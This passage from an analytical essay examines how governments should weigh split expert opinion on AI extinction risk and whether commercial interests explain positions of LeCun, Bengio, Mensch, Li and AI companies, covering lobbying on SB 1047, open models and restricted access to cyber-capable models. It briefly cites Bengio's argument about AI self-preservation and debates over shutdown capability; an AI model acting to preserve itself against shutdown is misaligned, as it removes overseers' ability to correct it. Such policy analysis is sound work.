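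These results suggest that a government can weaken a scientist's warning without refuting it, by seating a sceptic next to the scientist. But AI researchers are not nearly unanimous, so a panel with LeCun and Hinton distorts the range of opinion in a different way, by leaving out everyone in between. A minister who hears only "zero" and "50 percent" will not learn that most of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought disaster unlikely but possible.

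Experiments on AI itself have found smaller effects. Before the last part of Field's survey, each respondent was randomly assigned to read a warning by Stuart Russell, two more dramatic pieces about future dangers, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. However, these readers were experts, and only 87 of them reached that part of the survey. At the Munk Debate, the lay audience's recorded vote moved by only three points.

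### Is this tobacco and climate again?

Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, which delayed policy for years. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the best-known account of that delay, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few eminent American physicists disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and later helped found an institute that cast doubt on climate science. Companies facing regulation could postpone it just by keeping the scientific question open.

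The comparison partly fits. Seitz earned his standing in physics and used it to argue about cancer, much as a prize for neural networks now lends weight to opinions about whether humanity will survive. Officials who dislike a rule still find eminent skeptics useful, as they did then.

The rest of the comparison fails. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths. Climate scientists have measured the warming and can explain it with known physics. AI researchers have no comparable measurements of extinction risk and no consensus, as the International AI Safety Report says in each edition. Seitz was also an outsider in the fields he disputed, whereas LeCun helped invent the technology being debated. "Denial" makes little sense as a word for an opinion that 43 percent of Field's respondents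 shared in a milder form.

The tobacco industry's scientists asked for more research on the grounds that nobody could yet be sure. In the AI debate, by contrast, it is mostly Bengio who argues from uncertainty, and he uses it to support precaution. LeCun says he knows how to keep machines under control.

### What to do with a split

A government could simply average the opinions. Let *w* be the weight it gives to Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 percent within a decade, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to LeCun, who puts it at about zero. The combined estimate is then

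0.1*w* + 0 × (1 − *w*) = 0.1*w*.

If officials think LeCun nine times as credible as Hinton, *w* is 0.1 and the estimate is 1 percent. The estimate falls to Ng's one in 10 million only if *w* is one in a million. Expert disagreement therefore doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible, unless officials are almost certain that the worried experts are wrong.

Averaging experts' estimates is flawed because the largest numbers have the most influence. Given equal weight, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, would raise the average far more than Hinton. Grace and colleagues point out that an average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, but this is true only if the errors partly cancel out, and experts who have read the same few books may all be wrong in the same direction. The average is a reason for governments to keep considering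 the risk, but not to adopt any particular rule.

Officials would learn more by asking researchers for predictions that can soon be tested. They could ask LeCun what a language model would have to do by 2028 to change his mind, and Bengio what test results by then would make him less afraid. They could also ask superforecasters and researchers who have not signed public statements on the issue. If an advisory body kept the answers on file, the next minister could judge these people by their track records rather than their prizes.

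## Do commercial interests explain either side's position?

Commercial interests explain a good deal about which laws people campaigned for, but much less about what the scientists believe. Nearly everyone in this dispute earns a living from AI or from work on its risks. When governments first asked for LeCun's advice, he worked for a company that published open-weight models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic sell the technology they warn about.

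### What the sceptics have at stake

LeCun joined Meta in 2013 and was involved in its decision to publish its Llama models, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give models away, and it gained when outside developers improved them. Limits on open models, which some people wanted because they feared catastrophe, would have hurt Meta.

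Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. By March 2026 his company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Jeff Bezos's investment office, Nvidia, Samsung and the Paris firm Cathay Innovation, according to Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* (2026). The investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new investment. AMI is based in Paris and has a French chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, while LeCun is executive chairman. The company builds world models, so LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end now also helps it sell its product.

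Cédric O, who had served with LeCun on the French AI Commission, told a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that LeCun had raised money for his company on a mere idea and would probably fail (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He said LeCun would next need €15 billion, which few European investors could supply. O meant this as praise for risk-taking, but a founder who will need that much money also has a strong reason to keep sounding sure.

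Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in 2024. It raised about $230 million before February 2026 and another $1 billion that month, including $200 million from the software maker Autodesk, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Another backer is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned hard against California's SB 1047.

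Garrison Lovely and a co-author (2024) point out in *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the firm's campaign, that Li did not mention that connection in her Fortune article against the bill. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so World Labs had little to fear at first. Li also wrote, much as the firm had, that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. Senator Wiener had already amended the bill to clarify that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. Developers might still have hesitated to publish models under such a law, but Li should have told readers who had invested in her company.

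Arthur Mensch of Mistral has the clearest commercial interest. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he called warnings of extreme risk "mostly distraction tactics", as Le Monde reported in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He thought the real danger was that AI assistants would influence how people think and vote, and that the people who warned of extreme risks controlled those assistants. Mistral sells a European assistant, which is one remedy for that danger.

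Three months later he told the French inquiry that Mistral was worth €12 billion and hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he described publishing open models as a way to displace established companies. The French state, which had asked him for advice, is also a Mistral customer through its digital directorate and national employment agency, and Mistral works with the armed forces ministry.

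### The letter to President Biden

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that included plans for government testing of AI models. Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter of protest within days. LeCun and Mensch signed it, as did the game programmer John Carmack and the heads of Shopify and Replit. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued that reporting to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, according to the Press Herald.

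The letter's signatories wrote that recent advances had "resolved" the "black box" nature of AI models, a problem that advocates of AI safety often raised. This was false. Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside a neural network, had not solved the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability lead called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later retracted it, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, sets out problems that were still unsolved more than a year after the letter.

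LeCun's signature on the letter is hard to reconcile with his statement that June that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". He may not have read the letter closely either. His signing it is the clearest case in which his standing supported a false statement to a government, and the statement helped his employer's case for open models.

A month later Casado complained to senators that people who predicted the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data" (Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). It was fair to ask for data, but his firm's letter had not met that standard. The same month, Andreessen Horowitz led a €385 million investment in Mistral. The false sentence does not make the rest of the letter wrong, and small firms may have struggled with the reporting rules.

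Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from around the time of the Bletchley summit, is more careful. It admits that open models carry risks but says public scrutiny makes technology safer. The signatories included LeCun, Ng, Mensch, O, Anne Bouverot and the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. So the Commission's co-chair, at least three of its members and a minister had publicly taken a position on open models months before the Commission recommended supporting them. Commerce was not the only motive, because Alondra Nelson, the journalist Maria Ressa and several civil liberties groups signed too.

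### What those who warn have at stake

A warning that AI could end humanity also implies to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The sums involved are far larger than LeCun's. O told the inquiry that OpenAI had recently raised €180 billion.

Safety groups also have financial interests, since they depend on donors who share their concern. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars. The Center for AI Safety received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If these groups concluded that the risk was negligible, they would probably lose much of their income.

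Some donors also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn later signed the pause letter against his own financial interest, at least in the short run, since a pause would have held Anthropic back too.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing his alternative to AI agents, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn. Both he and LeCun now run organisations that build the remedy each recommends, though LeCun's has over thirty times as much money and could make him rich. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has invested in LeCun's company and supported LawZero through his philanthropy.

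### Do the warnings shut out competitors?

In October 2023, Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear to hold back open-source AI. LeCun made a similar charge on X that month, naming Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". A British parliamentary committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

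The charge describes a real mechanism, since a large company could gain from a safety rule that costs it money if the rule drove smaller rivals out. If a rule cost every AI developer €10 million a year, that would be 1 percent of the revenue Mistral was aiming for, but only 0.1 percent for a company with ten times that revenue. Legislators can avoid most of this effect by exempting smaller developers, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold.

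The companies that warn of extinction risk have a mixed record of lobbying for strict, costly rules. If the warnings were mainly a way to shut out competitors, these companies should have lobbied for such rules.

| Issue | What the companies did | Does it fit the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI, 2023 | Microsoft supported licensing by an independent public body. Altman supported rules for established companies with powerful models, but warned against harming competition. | Partly |
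| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for a weaker version. | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted companies to satisfy state rules by signing a European code or working with a federal agency. | Only for Anthropic |
| Chinese open models, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic warned Washington about them. | Yes |
| Federal vetting, June 2026 | OpenAI proposed stricter checks than President Trump's order contained. | Possibly |

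SB 1047 is the strongest evidence against the charge. The bill addressed catastrophic risk and spared small developers, yet OpenAI lobbied against it alongside Andreessen Horowitz. Over a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported it, some against their employers' wishes. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Elon Musk, who owned a rival lab, also endorsed it. In 2025 an OpenAI executive joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching a $100 million fund to oppose what they considered excessive AI regulation.

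The charge of commercial motive fits best in the debate over open models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter defending open models while American officials were discussing sanctions on Chinese developers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were "notably absent" and that both had warned the government about strong Chinese open models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic still had not. Anthropic competes with those models, so it has a commercial motive to oppose them. But someone who sincerely feared AI weapons would also oppose publishing powerful models that nobody can recall, so Anthropic's lobbying doesn't show which motive is stronger.

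The accusation of self-interest applies to both camps, because the letter's supporters also had commercial motives. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and that Meta and Mistral build open models. Whatever the companies believe about extinction, their behaviour is easier to explain if they want rules that suit them, preferably ones they helped to write.

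### A powerful model for a few

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that most of them were American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and that the European Union had no access.

On 12 June the American government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, citing national security. British hospitals and companies lost Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. Evans (2026) wrote that by late June the government had allowed access only for about 100 named American companies and agencies.

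LeCun criticised both decisions at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, a few days after the order. He compared the American ban to banning the printing press. He responded to Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos by saying there was "a great deal of arrogance" in thinking that only a few people could control AI. Maddyness quotes him as calling such limits "nothing more than a form of control". He agreed, however, that people must reduce the risks of AI.

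LeCun's audience had just learned how quickly Washington could cut them off. The EU depends on other countries for more than 80 percent of its technology, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation that relies on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. LeCun's proposed remedy was Project Tapestry, an open model he had launched with a coalition in April. Any country could adapt it to its own languages and values. He said several governments had told him they wanted control over their own AI.

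His complaint about who should decide is strong, because Anthropic chose which companies could protect themselves first and Europeans had no vote. His case is much weaker on the danger. Unlike a printed Bible, a model that finds security flaws can help attackers break into a hospital's computers, though it can also help defenders. If the people who maintain widely used software get the model first, they can repair flaws before criminals exploit them. A wider and more international list of defenders would answer much of his objection without releasing the model to everyone.

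Europeans could agree with him about sovereignty without doubting extinction risk. Nolan quotes Bengio, who also feared a world of "two hegemons" and called the matter one of democracy. But the dispute helped European companies, and politicians turned their attention to Mistral, which was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. It hurt Anthropic, which had asked for regulation, only for a government order to cut off foreign customers from its best models. If Anthropic had meant to use safety fears to gain an advantage over its rivals, the attempt backfired.

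### Did views change with employers?

A commercial interest affects how much to trust what a scientist reports, but not whether the scientist's argument is sound. Suppose a scientist with nothing to gain would call AI safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe, and 30 percent of the time if it were not. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that AI is safe should raise that estimate to 75 percent after hearing the scientist call it safe. If a company's chief scientist would call AI safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe, and 80 percent of the time if it were not, the same statement should raise the listener's estimate only to 53 percent.

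A listener can still check a chief scientist's argument, whatever his commercial interests. LeCun's formula about errors in language models would have the same flaws if someone with no stake in AI had written it. Donors who fear extinction fund Bengio's institute, but that does not make his argument about self-preservation false.

Timing offers a rough test of whether an interest produced a belief. If it did, people's views should change when they change jobs.

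Commercial interests do not explain LeCun's position. He rejected extinction risk at Meta and still did so at AMI Labs, although both jobs gave him reasons to favour open models. His criticism of language models is stronger evidence, because he made it while Meta was spending heavily on them. Ng's case is a better test. In 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and his opinion has changed little since he left the company in 2017.

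Hinton changed his mind before he left Google, and left so he could speak freely. His case suggests that employers affect what people say in public more than what they think. Bengio became worried in 2023 without changing jobs, two years before he founded LawZero.

Li's company, World Labs, may have affected her tone on extinction risk, but there is little sign that it changed her priorities. Her timing looks more suspicious because she became more dismissive of the risk in 2024, the year she founded the company. She had already ranked other dangers first, though, and she later co-led a group that recommended new duties for AI developers, which Andreessen Horowitz did not want.

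### What advisers had to declare

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission describes its members as experts appointed "in a personal capacity". In describing its methods, it defines independence as freedom from the executive and the legislature, and does not mention independence from companies or any declaration of members' interests.

Other bodies ask for more:

| Body | What it requires |
|---|---|
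| French parliamentary inquiries | Witnesses must declare public or private interests that could influence their testimony, and swear to tell the truth |
| French health agencies | Under a law of 2011, expert advisers publish their links with companies |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Authors declare their interests confidentially, and a committee reviews them |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest |

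France therefore already had a stricter model in medicine when it set up the Commission. LeCun's job at Meta and Mensch's at Mistral were well known, so public declarations would have added little on that point. They could have shown shareholdings, though, and helped the Commission decide who should leave the room during particular discussions.

O was a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, and he advised it on public affairs during five of the Commission's six months of work, until February 2024. During that time the Commission prepared recommendations for a €10 billion fund to invest in AI and a tax credit for companies that rent computing power. Mistral could have benefited from both. O had a much more direct financial interest in those proposals than any he had in the few paragraphs on extinction.
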